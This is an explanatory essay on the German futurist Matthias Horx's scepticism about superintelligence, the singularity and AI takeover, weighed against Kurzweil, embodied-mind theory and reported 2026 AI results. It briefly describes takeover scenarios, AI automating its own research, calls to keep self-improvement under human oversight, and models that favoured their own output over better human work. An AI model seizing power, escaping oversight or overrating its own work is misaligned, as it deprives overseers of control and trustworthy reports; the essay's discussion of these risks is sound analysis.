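# Matthias Horx on superintelligence, the singularity and AI takeover

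## Who is Matthias Horx, and what does he deny about AI?

Matthias Horx, born in Düsseldorf on 25 January 1955, is a German trend and future researcher who has written more than 20 books, most of them about how societies change. He began as a journalist, founded several research and consulting firms, and has advised companies, newspapers and public institutions in the German-speaking countries about the future for about thirty years. He uses artificial intelligence selectively and expects it to bring benefits in medicine and energy supply, but he dismisses predictions that machines will overtake people, make them superfluous or rule over them.

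### A trend researcher's career

Horx wrote for the weekly DIE ZEIT and the monthly magazine Tempo before he made trends his profession. As Müller (2003), in *Alles wird gut*, tells it in a mocking portrait for the weekly Jungle World, the turn began in the early 1980s, when Horx took up a subject that German critical theory regarded as the enemy: consumption. What people buy, and the aesthetic codes by which they show where they belong, seemed to him good evidence of what they value. With the design professor Peter Wippermann he founded Trendbüro in Hamburg, a firm that watched social currents on behalf of large companies and turned them into marketing strategies. (The founding year is 1993 in DIGITAL X's *Matthias Horx*, a speaker profile for a business-technology event; Müller has 1992.)

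He left in 1996 to do more speculative work without a marketing brief, and set up the Zukunftsinstitut, or "Future Institute", in Vienna with an offshoot in Frankfurt. A few years later, Müller judged that Horx was back in marketing consultancy, where the money was. In 2023 Horx co-founded The Future:Project, a think tank for what its founders call holistic forecasting. He also writes a free online column and presents the podcast *Zukunftsfragen* with his wife, Oona Horx Strathern, and their son Tristan, who are both futurologists too.

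Horx's expertise is in social observation, not AI research. In TÜV Nord's *Matthias Horx* (2017), an interview with a German technical inspection company, he explained that the Zukunftsinstitut observes society and the economy, conducts experiments, describes how systems change and helps companies to transform themselves. In Pfister's *Alles wird sich neu formen* (2025), an interview for the magazine Schweizer Illustrierte, he described his method as a mix of statistics, systems theory, psychology and socio-economics, with results that often come close to philosophy. A trend researcher may well notice before an engineer does that people don't want a product such as a talking refrigerator. But Horx has no more authority than any other well-read outsider on whether a computer system can learn to plan, or to deceive the people who train it, so his claims about this have to be judged by his arguments.

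His forecasting record does not settle the matter either. In 2010 he predicted that within five or six years nobody would be talking about Facebook. When Josef Karg raised this with him in the Augsburger Allgemeine's *Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene* (2024), Horx admitted that he had been too quick, and also angry. But he added that the forecast had come true, just much later, which is hard to reconcile with his own complaint about technology forecasters who move a missed date back.

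German institutions have nevertheless given Horx a platform. In August 2023, the German government invited him to discuss AI with the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, on its official podcast (Bundesregierung, *Folge 62 Aus Regierungskreisen*, 2023). *The Guru of the Future* (Kopplin, 2009) had presented him to Deutsche Welle's audience as a modern-day prophet. Germany's central bank claims in a short biography on its website that he became the most influential trend and future researcher in the German-speaking world (Bundesbank, *Kurzbiografie Matthias Horx*). Most of the biography's wording matches the text on Horx's own site (Horx Future GmbH, *Themes*), so it is better evidence of his access than of independent judgement.

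Müller had an unkind explanation for Horx's success. In Müller's account, marketing departments could no longer learn much about their customers from age, sex and education. They wanted guidance and no bad news, and Horx told them not to be afraid. Horx has been nearly as blunt about his profession. In *The Strange Future*, a 2017 essay for Monocle, he placed futurists in the entertainment business, where fame depends on making memorable claims and hardly at all on being right.

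### Superintelligence, singularity, takeover and alignment

Four terms recur in the debate that Horx is answering. A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent with his 2014 book, known in German as *Superintelligenz*.

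The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous, above all with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds its sequel thought-provoking but far too idealistic about the ethical and social problems such a change would bring. Some people now use the word to describe the present, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that we are already in the singularity. The German AI researcher Andreas Dengel objects to that rhetoric as hype in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, so distrust of the word is not limited to trend researchers.

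An *AI takeover* is a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Bostrom again did the most to bring the idea to the general public. His German publisher writes that the fate of our species might come to depend on a superintelligence, as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the research on that problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought it to a wide readership with *Human Compatible* (2019). Horx did not discuss alignment in his interviews with TÜV Nord, the Augsburger Allgemeine or Pfister, although anyone who fears a takeover will regard it as the central difficulty.

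### Four separate denials

Saying that Horx "doesn't believe in AI taking over" probably merges several claims. A person can deny that AI will become conscious, surpass human intelligence, replace people, or dominate them, and denying one of these doesn't require denying the others. A machine might outperform everyone at every intellectual task without feeling anything. Software no more intelligent than an average clerk could still replace many clerks. And a system could in principle seize power without being conscious.

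Horx has been clearest about consciousness. On 21 June 2017 he told TÜV Nord that the debate confuses consciousness with intelligence, by which he meant the ability to operate logically. He said that feelings, instinct, intuition and soul exist only in "carbon-based bodies". He did not say that no machine will ever be conscious, but his statement clearly implies it, since computers are not carbon-based bodies in his sense.

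Horx has only implied an answer to whether AI will surpass human intelligence. He comes closest in his 2017 essay for Monocle, where he says Kurzweil is famous because the singularity is a "fascinating mad (and sad)" idea, not because it is coming. That remark rejects the singularity but doesn't rule out a superintelligence that arrives slowly, with no runaway moment. By his own definition from the same year, intelligence is just the ability to operate logically, and nothing he said in an interview with TÜV Nord rules out a machine having more of it than any human. He conceded in that interview that expert systems could take over driving or the identification of standard tumours, but argued that much of what is existentially crucial for people lies beyond the reach of "mechanical intelligence", however good it gets.

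In the interview of 6 January 2025, Pfister asked Horx whether AI will replace us. Horx said no, because people remain indispensable where emotional and complex matters are concerned. That reason applies more to a nurse or a negotiator than to someone who processes forms, and Horx did not say what he expects for routine jobs. Companies hear that AI will let them save staff and raise productivity, but he thinks this is often a fallacy, since improving and weighing up AI output usually takes more effort than leaving the job to a practised team. That claim about effort can be tested by measurement, unlike his statement about carbon-based bodies.

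Horx has dismissed the idea of AI domination mainly by making fun of it. His Monocle essay lists the standard "Future Talk" of magazine supplements, including fully automated houses, cyberspace and the prediction that artificial intelligence will come "over" us. The English is odd, but *Die seltsame Zukunft*, a shortened German version (Horx, 2022), makes the meaning clear by using the verb *übernehmen*, to take over. The list is weak evidence of what he thinks is false, because he was mocking the monotony of futurist talk as much as its content. It also includes self-driving cars, yet in the same year he told TÜV Nord that his Tesla proved computers really can learn to drive. No dated statement has been found in which Horx says outright that AI systems could not gain power over humanity, so this denial, the one that matters most for the debate about AI risk, can only be attributed to him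 by implication.

### From 2017 to 2026

Horx was once much more favourable to merging people and machines. Müller describes an earlier book by Horx about eight "spheres" of the future. In it, "extropian" technology cancels the law that all matter decays, and "transhumanism", a symbiosis of human and machine, comes next. Müller was writing to ridicule Horx and quotes little of the book, but the views described there still differ greatly from Horx's 2017 remarks about carbon-based bodies.

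In 2017 his target was the people who talk about the future. Much of what one heard about AI was "pure hype", he said to TÜV Nord, and its horror stories would at some point become as irrefutable as religious myths. He put AI into a general story about digital technology, which had enjoyed its pioneering phase and would now have to fit itself to human dimensions. (His Technolution model, in which technology evolves under the pressure of human needs and resistances, is the worked-out form of that thought.)

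The fourth rule in Horx's 2019 book, *15 1/2 Regeln für die Zukunft*, is to trust natural intelligence, his term for human intelligence, instead of being afraid of artificial intelligence. The seventh is not to confuse yourself with your fear. He had already argued in Kompass' *Zukunft braucht Mut* (2016) that people project their inner fears onto the world, though he was discussing the future in general there, not AI. The fourth rule commits him to very little about machines, since it recommends an attitude and makes no prediction.

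Horx (2020) published *The Post Corona World* on 26 March 2020, in the first weeks of the lockdowns. The essay is an exercise he calls re-gnosis, which means imagining oneself in the future (here, September 2020) and looking back. From that imagined September, he wrote that the "much-vaunted artificial intelligence" had "only had a limited effect on Corona", while human social intelligence had helped, and that the big technology hype was over. His claim about AI's performance was therefore a guess about how things would turn out, not a finding. The German version of the Monocle essay appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, but its argument dates from 2017, and it lacks the sentence about Kurzweil.

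By the time of the Augsburger Allgemeine interview on 30 December 2024, Horx was warning that the internet and AI are changing how we communicate with ourselves and the world "in a dangerous way". He called this the third media crisis in human history, after those that followed the invention of writing and of printing. He recalled that the printing press had fed religious fanaticism and made a bestseller of the *Hexenhammer*, a manual for persecuting witches. The danger he describes comes from what people do to one another with a new medium they have not yet learned to handle, and it does not require a machine with aims of its own. He expected the remedy to come from society too, because he holds that every one-sided development provokes a movement against it. His example was the Scandinavian push to ban smartphones for under-15s.

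A week later, in the conversation with Pfister, Horx said that the euphoria about AI is driven to an extreme degree by economic interests. In his view, AI makes life easier where it works quietly, developing cancer drugs or coordinating the flow of electricity from millions of solar panels. He expects that it will eventually lead people back to their humanity, because they will learn how to live with it.

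Between 2017 and 2025, Horx's attention shifted from what machines lack to what people and companies do with them. Some of this shift is due to different questions, since TÜV Nord had asked for a forecast about AI and Pfister asked about replacement. He did not withdraw his earlier claims in the later interviews.

Later in 2025 he spoke at DIGITAL X under the title "KI am Wendepunkt: Was kommt – und was bleibt?" (AI at the turning point: what is coming, and what will remain?). His column and podcast continue in 2026, and both appear on his website in Horx Future GmbH's *Futurism Today*, but no dated statement by him on AI from that year has been found. The closest evidence is his lecture programme as of March 2026, which offered two lectures, neither of them about AI. The lecture on the world of 2050 would presumably cover AI under the heading "Digital Peak", where Horx Future GmbH promises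 an account of how the digital cycle passes its peak "and loses the hype". He gave TÜV Nord almost the same view in 2017. In the statements found so far, he hasn't said whether the AI advances since March 2026 have made him doubt it.

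## Why does Horx think forecasts like the singularity go wrong?

Horx thinks forecasters go wrong when they extend a technical trend without considering how people will react to it. Whether that objection applies to the singularity depends on the argument for it, and the best-known argument is Ray Kurzweil's.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which are used to build the next stage, so progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. As a process such as computation gets cheaper, people also put more resources into it, which increases the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expects another to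 take over each time.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in this trend.

Kurzweil then takes a much bigger step, from computing to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. His totals follow if the first decade of the century runs at twice the old rate, the second at four times and the third at eight times. After 25 years that gives 20 + 40 + 40, or a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and after ten decades about 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but progress in general has no unit comparable to calculations per second. Kurzweil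 supports the doubling with a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and his choice of milestones is open to dispute.

The singularity follows once machines can improve their own thinking. Kurzweil calls it "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

Horx mentions Kurzweil by name in the Monocle essay, but only to explain why he is famous, and he does not address the law of accelerating returns there. Tristan Horx also included a neutral summary of Kurzweil in a list of futurists he compiled for Horx Zukunftsinstitut's *Zukunfts-Pioniere* (2012). The discussion below therefore applies Horx's general argument about technology forecasts to Kurzweil.

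### Two meanings of "linear"

The most common forecasting error, according to Horx Zukunftsinstitut's *Prognostische Irrtümer (und ihre Gründe)* (2010), is to take the known path from A to B and extend it to C. Between B and C, people adapt, politics and markets respond, and the conditions around the trend change. Horx's standard example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted at the end of the eighteenth century that population growth would lead to mass famine. Malthus did not foresee that farms would become more productive or that birth rates would fall.

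Kurzweil also blames bad forecasts on linear thinking, by which he means expecting equal steps where growth is exponential. Horx uses the term for extending a curve of any shape without allowing for reactions to it, so even an exponential curve drawn from 2001 to 2045 is "linear" in his sense. This is a fair complaint about Kurzweil's larger claim. Kurzweil knows that people may resist, and he discusses the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to relinquish some technologies, but his law doesn't account for resistance.

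Yet the Malthus example doesn't support Horx as clearly as he thinks. One of the reactions Malthus missed was faster technical progress. Allowing for reactions makes a forecast less certain, but it gives no general reason to expect slower change.

### The Technolution model

Horx proposes his own model, which he calls Technolution. He published it as a book in 2007, and *Das Technolution-Modell* (2010), from his firm Horx Zukunftsinstitut, presented it as a forecasting tool.

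Horx's model starts from the idea that technologies result from human wishes, agreements, interests and fears. Each technology also needs a "socio-technology", the habits and skills people need to use it. A talk summary on his website, *The co-evolution between technology and humankind*, contrasts this with technology developing in a line "from invention to invention". For example, he argues that women's rising incomes and influence in the 1980s greatly increased the variety of car models, which nobody could have derived from engineering alone.

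Five motives drive a technology forward. Mobility includes the promise of independence as well as physical movement. Power includes war, and military spending funded the catapults of antiquity. Rationalisation is businesses' wish to produce more efficiently. Control is the wish to master nature, and status is the prestige a device brings its owner.

Four brakes work against these. The first is social inertia, which keeps people printing out emails. The second is sunk infrastructure. Magnetic trains, for example, may never run because societies have already spent so much on roads. The third is the fear of losing control, since complex technology makes its users dependent and can humiliate them. The fourth is ethical crisis, because Horx thinks people want improvements on what they know and do not want to overcome human limits.

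The forecaster then scores each driver and each resistance on a scale from −5 to +4. The worked example is the touchscreen. Further columns cover how easy the technology is to try, whether it has an immediate advantage, whether it fits older equipment, how far its price has fallen and whether sales have reached a critical mass. The forecaster then uses these entries to draw a curve over time, with thresholds of resistance and points where the path may fork.

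The scores below illustrate this scheme by applying it to generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They are not Horx's own.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +1 | Helps with translation and travel, but moves nobody |
| Power | +4 | Armies, states and companies all want an advantage |
| Rationalisation | +4 | Promises cheaper office work and software |
| Control | +2 | Helps people to model and manage complex systems |
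| Status | +2 | Firms and users like to appear modern |
| Social inertia | −2 | Workers have routines, but typing a question is easy |
| Sunk infrastructure | −1 | Runs on existing phones and computers, though data centres cost a lot |
| Fear of losing control | −4 | Touches jobs, judgement and security |
| Ethical crises | −3 | Raises disputes over authorship, deception and human dignity |

The drivers add up to 13 and the brakes to −10, which leaves +3. A sceptic who gave rationalisation +2 and sunk infrastructure −3 would get −1. The 2010 paper has no rule for choosing between these scores or for weighting the factors, so the total is worth little. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. A chatbot does very well on the additional questions because anyone can try one within a minute, and someone who applied the model honestly in 2022 should probably have predicted a fast start for chatbots.

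The table also has no row for how good the technology is or how quickly it improves, which is what Kurzweil's curve tracks. All nine factors concern what people want and what they put up with.

### Spread and capability

Horx's firm claims in the same paper that basic technologies always take about a century to come into general use. It then names two exceptions, radio and television, which reached nearly every household in only 20 years. These exceptions contradict the word "always", and both are information media, the kind of technology a chatbot most resembles.

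The adoption figures for 2026 give Horx some support. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. This is far ahead of a hundred-year schedule for a four-year-old product. Still, the gap between occasional and daily use is roughly what one would expect if habits and routines slow adoption.

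AI has improved quickly even though most employees still do not use it every day. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new high of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. These figures don't prove Kurzweil's law, because a steady gain in index points could reflect either steady or exponential growth in the underlying capability.

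Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This departs from the simplest version of Kurzweil's story, in which cheaper hardware drives most of the improvement, though Kurzweil did allow for many layers of innovation. It is also a problem for Horx, because a town that can refuse a data centre has no comparable way to refuse a better training method. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on infrastructure can still slow progress.

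### Do the brakes hold when AI helps to build AI?

Most technologies need customers to improve, so the brakes Horx describes normally slow development as well as sales. But an AI company that uses its own models for research is its own customer, and can improve them without first winning over sceptical office managers or users who keep to their old habits.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report that these capabilities are improving rapidly in publicly available models and getting harder to measure. It is much less clear how much this speeds up research. METR's staff had unusually good access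 to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

So two of Horx's brakes, social inertia and sunk infrastructure, probably weaken inside a laboratory whose staff are keen to use the new tools, but the fear of losing control does not. Kaplan himself writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI improving AI with nobody in charge of the process. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

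Such a limit could apply to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A cap on loss alone would leave developers free to make gains in that second stage. People could use a limit to slow AI development, as Horx would expect, but somebody has to design it and competitors have to agree to use it. His model gives no reason to assume that they will do so in time.

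### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Horx's second complaint is more about the forecasters than the technology. When a predicted technology fails to appear, they say it will simply come later, a pattern he calls the runaway narrative. In the Monocle essay he concludes that long-term technology forecasts can never be falsified. In the first of his *15½ Regeln*, he uses the term "future bullshit" for sensational or pointless visions.

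The complaint applies better to predictions of flying cars than to Kurzweil, who has named years. If no AI has reached the human level by the end of 2029, he will have been wrong. His dates of 2029 and 2045 are for different events, though an article from Porsche can make it look as if he moved a date, because it links 2045 with his 2005 book and 2029 with its 2024 sequel. His law of accelerating returns is harder to test. He expects a new computing method to replace any that stalls, but without a deadline for the replacement, no pause would count as evidence against the law.

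Forecasters who say "it will come later" are sometimes right, since a missed date doesn't show that the idea was nonsense. In a passage from the Technolution book, which his firm reprinted in *Prognostische Irrtümer*, Horx made fun of people still waiting for voice-controlled houses, self-driving cars and drugs that keep everyone slim. He ended with "Wer's glaubt, wird selig!", German for, roughly, "only a fool would believe it". By 2017 he was telling TÜV Nord that his own Tesla proved computers can learn to drive.

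Horx has himself made forecasts too far ahead for anyone alive to check. Müller reports that Horx told an Austrian marketing magazine he could see more than a thousand years into probable futures.

The second rule in his *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft*, that every trend creates a counter-trend, has a similar weakness. In the Augsburger Allgemeine he called this the dialectic of the world and said we can trust it. He pointed out that people once expected printed books to vanish soon, but publishers now print almost as many as before, only different ones.

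Horx's rule is a sensible warning against extrapolating in straight lines, but as a law it is close to irrefutable because he does not define how one-sided a development must be, how strong the reaction must be or when it must come. Almost any protest counts as confirmation, and if there is no protest, one may still come. The runaway narrative has the same problem. The rule becomes testable when Horx applies it to a specific case, as he did by predicting that smartphone bans for under-15s would prevail. Even then, the existence of a counter-trend doesn't show whether it will succeed. The proposals to pace AI development are a counter-trend by any reasonable definition, but they could still fail to restrain it.

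In 2010, Horx did commit himself to a date when he forecast that Facebook would soon be forgotten. He has admitted to haste and anger, but he also defended the forecast in the Augsburger Allgemeine with a runaway narrative of his own, in which Facebook had long outlived its time and the forecast had merely come true late. His interviewer had made this defence easier by suggesting that Facebook is now mainly a place for older people. But a company can lose young users and still be talked about. Horx added that his kind of research is increasingly about understanding "spaces of possibility" rather than dates. That may well be wiser, but it also leaves critics with fewer claims to check.

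### Is it research?

The sociologist Holger Rust made the harshest case against commercial trend research, Horx's field. In *Zukunftsillusionen*, Rust (2008) calls it "tabloid research" and often "methodological charlatanry", assembled from anecdotes and fragments of other people's findings. He accuses the industry of opportunism, by which he means a methodological fault rather than a moral one, because researchers fit their studies to what a client needs or to the publicity they want. He lists ten requirements, including a clear question, testable hypotheses, a sample that others can reconstruct, proof of validity and clear labelling of speculation, and finds serious defects under every one. He names Horx for his "metacognitive" futures research, which he counts among the vague descriptions that trend researchers give of their methods.

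Rust has a stake in the matter because he worries that the industry damages the job prospects of social science students, but his criteria are reasonable. The Technolution paper, published two years after his book, meets some of them because it has named factors and a scale. In the paper, the firm also claims that the system has proved more valid in practice than conventional Delphi studies (structured surveys of experts) and promises "the most reliable" technology-forecasting model available. It gives no data to support either statement.

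No direct reply from Horx to Rust has been found. Horx Zukunftsinstitut's *Ist die Trend- und Zukunftsforschung eine Wissenschaft?* (2010) gives his general defence. It appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom science advances through bold conjectures and attempts to refute them. Horx argues that the public demands more precision than forecasts can deliver, because they can only give probabilities. He attributes much of the academic hostility to envy, over-specialisation and ideology, especially in the social sciences. Some critics may have such motives, but these don't affect whether a forecast came true. The appeal to Popper is also risky for Horx, because his counter-trend rule is hard to refute.

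Two years later, his firm conceded much of Rust's point. In *Zukunfts-Pioniere*, it called trend research guided by advertising and marketing corrupt in principle, and argued for empirical work whose assumptions researchers can test against reality. For the Technolution model, that would mean publishing scores for a set of technologies in advance, with dates, then counting the hits and misses.

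## Why does Horx think machines cannot replace human intelligence?

Horx thinks machines cannot replace human intelligence because it depends on feelings, instincts and a living body. His argument is a good reason to want people in some jobs, but it is a poor guide to which jobs machines can do, and some AI results from 2026 are strong evidence against it.

### The reasoning behind rule 4

The reasons that fit the fourth rule in Horx's 2019 book, to trust natural intelligence instead of fearing the artificial kind, come from interviews he gave in 2017, 2023 and 2025. Put together, they run roughly like this:

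1. Intelligence in the narrow sense is the ability to operate logically, and machines can have it.
2. Human intelligence is also spontaneous and creative, with seemingly irrational elements that have to do with feelings, the body and instincts.
3. Feelings, instinct, intuition and soul exist only in carbon-based bodies.
4. Much of what is existentially crucial for people requires them.
5. Therefore people remain indispensable in emotional and complex matters.

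Speaking to TÜV Nord in 2017, Horx made the points about logic, carbon and what is crucial. He described human intelligence on the Bundesregierung podcast in August 2023 and gave the conclusion to Pfister in January 2025. He did not say that the conclusion follows from the earlier points.

The weak point in Horx's argument is the word "complex". His premises give some support to the idea that emotional matters need people, but they don't cover complexity, and plenty of complex work involves little emotion. A long mathematical proof, for example, consists of logical operations, which Horx accepts that machines can perform. He would need to show that complex work usually depends on feeling as well, which is plausible for a peace negotiation but much less so for a tax return.

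Horx also doesn't separate what machines can't do from what they shouldn't do. He said on the podcast that computers "can never and may never" replace many activities, including economic ones. His example was nursing care, where people he calls "dataists" or data fetishists believe that robots could take over from human carers. Someone might object on moral grounds to a robot carer that works perfectly, because a frail person deserves human company, but there would be little need for that objection if such a robot were impossible.

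The advice not to be afraid goes further, and Horx himself gave a reason to doubt it. When the podcast's host brought up "German Angst", Horx warned against using the phrase as a reproach. He said fear can be hysterical, but it can also be an instinct that something is not quite right. Horx counts instinct as part of natural intelligence, so a person who trusts it may still come to fear AI.

### Feelings, bodies and tasks

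Horx makes three claims that need different evidence: that machines have no consciousness or feelings, that intelligence requires a living body, and that machines cannot do certain tasks.

Horx may well be right that today's machines feel nothing, though there is no agreed test for feeling. But he also insisted in 2017 that consciousness and intelligence are different. If they are, we can't judge how intelligent a machine can become from its lack of consciousness.

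A serious theory supports the claim about the body, although Horx did not refer to it in these interviews. Supporters of *embodied intelligence* hold that thinking depends on a living body that has needs and feelings and acts in the world. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out an influential version in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected the idea that the mind receives and processes data about a ready-made world, and argued that creatures learn what their world is like by moving about in it.

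One of their examples is an experiment on kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. The kittens grew up in the dark and came into the light only for sessions in pairs. One kitten walked about in a harness and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walkers behaved normally, but the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges as if blind, because they had never connected what they saw with their own movements.

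The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a similar case for feelings in *Descartes' Error* (1994), and his evidence supports Horx's view better than anything Horx offered himself. Damasio described a patient, Elliot, whose surgeons had removed a brain tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio concluded that feelings normally help people choose by marking some options as good or bad before they have reasoned everything through.

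Neither case is enough to show that intelligence must be carbon-based. The kittens needed to move, and a robot can move. Elliot needed a way to tell which options mattered, and it is unclear whether only feelings can provide one. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson gave a stronger argument, that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. A computer has no such stake in anything. If Thompson is right, machines lack something basic to minds as we know them, but they could still be good at tasks such as chemistry.

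Functionalists reject the premise about carbon. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, with typical causes, interactions with other states and typical effects on behaviour. Hilary Putnam argued in a 1967 paper, later known as *The Nature of Mental States*, that an octopus can be in pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, because what makes a state pain is what it does. By the same reasoning, a machine with the right organisation could think and feel, whatever it is made of.

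This reply has a well-known difficulty. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined a vast number of people linked by radio, each doing the job of one brain cell. The network would be organised like a mind, yet it is hard to believe that it would feel a toothache. So functionalism may be wrong about feelings. Horx's claim about tasks can be assessed without settling that question, because it requires only the much weaker assumption that a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it.

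### Can machines handle complex work?

In the 2017 interview, Horx named only a few things machines could do: drive, identify standard tumours and regulate city traffic. By the end of 2026, they could do many more.

The clearest result against Horx comes from mathematics. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with the rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. With ten rows, each has more than 3.6 million terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it quickly even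 for large tables. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the table's size.

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Horx could answer that proving theorems is just operating logically, which he never denied machines could do. That would be consistent, but he would have to give up the word "complex". It would also make his link between creativity and the body harder to defend, since specialists had failed to find such a proof for more than four decades.

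Medicine is closer to what Horx cares about. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

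These figures count against Horx, because the hardest cases are the opposite of the "standard tumours" he had in mind. They don't bear on his claim about emotional matters, since a simulated patient isn't frightened and doesn't hide how much he drinks, and nobody has to talk to his wife afterwards. The physicians were also generalists, so specialists might have done better on the rare diseases. Still, the machine was better at diagnosis in these cases, and diagnosis is surely among the things that are existentially crucial for people.

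Findings from the research group Epoch AI support Horx. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

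How the models failed matters more here than their scores. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Horx had told Pfister that people must improve and weigh up what AI produces, and these models were weak at weighing up. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to leave the checking to them.

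But nothing in Epoch's results suggests that the models fall short because they lack bodies or feelings. They may have had too little training on open-ended work, where nobody can check an answer the way Lean checks a proof. If so, the gap could close without machines acquiring instincts. Horx was right that some complex work still needs people at the end of 2026, but this evidence doesn't support his reason, which would make the need permanent.

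### Does AI make more work than it saves?

In 2025, Horx raised two objections to the enthusiasm for AI in companies, and neither depends on the nature of the mind. He argued that economic interests drive this enthusiasm, and that correcting AI's output usually costs more than leaving the job to a practised team.

He had said much the same about digital technology in general on the 2023 podcast. He argued that companies often don't get the savings they expect, and that the promise of a highly productive digital society had not come true. He had watched firms in a "crisis of content and soul" buy a lot of computer equipment when their problem was their culture or a lack of ideas. He admitted that he had been a "very one-dimensional" advocate of digital strategies for many years. In the Augsburger Allgemeine, he offered an alternative, saying that growth comes from better cooperation and more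 humane company cultures, not from more work and consumption.

People closer to the technology share some of his suspicion. JARA's *Disillusionment in the US* (2025), from a research alliance in Aachen and Jülich, relays a warning by its member Holger Hoos that AI in the United States may be a bubble. Hoos thought that language models and self-driving cars were falling short of expectations, and saw AI's main potential in assisting people. He was speaking in August 2025, before the 2026 results described above, but investors can overpay even for technology that works. bidt (2025), the digital research institute directed by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, reports that she firmly rejects Silicon Valley's predictions of mass unemployment. These apparent warnings also advertise what the product can supposedly do.

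A commercial interest in a claim is only a reason to check it. Microsoft has an obvious interest in its diagnostic system, and Anthropic and OpenAI have one in their proofs, but Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof regardless of who profits from it. Horx also earns money from lectures, including one that promises to explain how the digital cycle loses its hype. His readiness to see hype has misled him before. *The post-digital age has already begun* (Wassermann, 2019) summarised a report in which Horx expected digital momentum to start wavering soon, but ChatGPT appeared less than four years later.

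The claim about correction is easier to test, for example in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The number per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

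This result would be very surprising if repairing AI code regularly took longer than writing it by hand. But it has limits, since developers told to double a count have a motive to split their work into smaller pieces, and the reversal rate counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. As the title suggests, the burden also moves to the reviewers, who may well be the practised team Horx had in mind.

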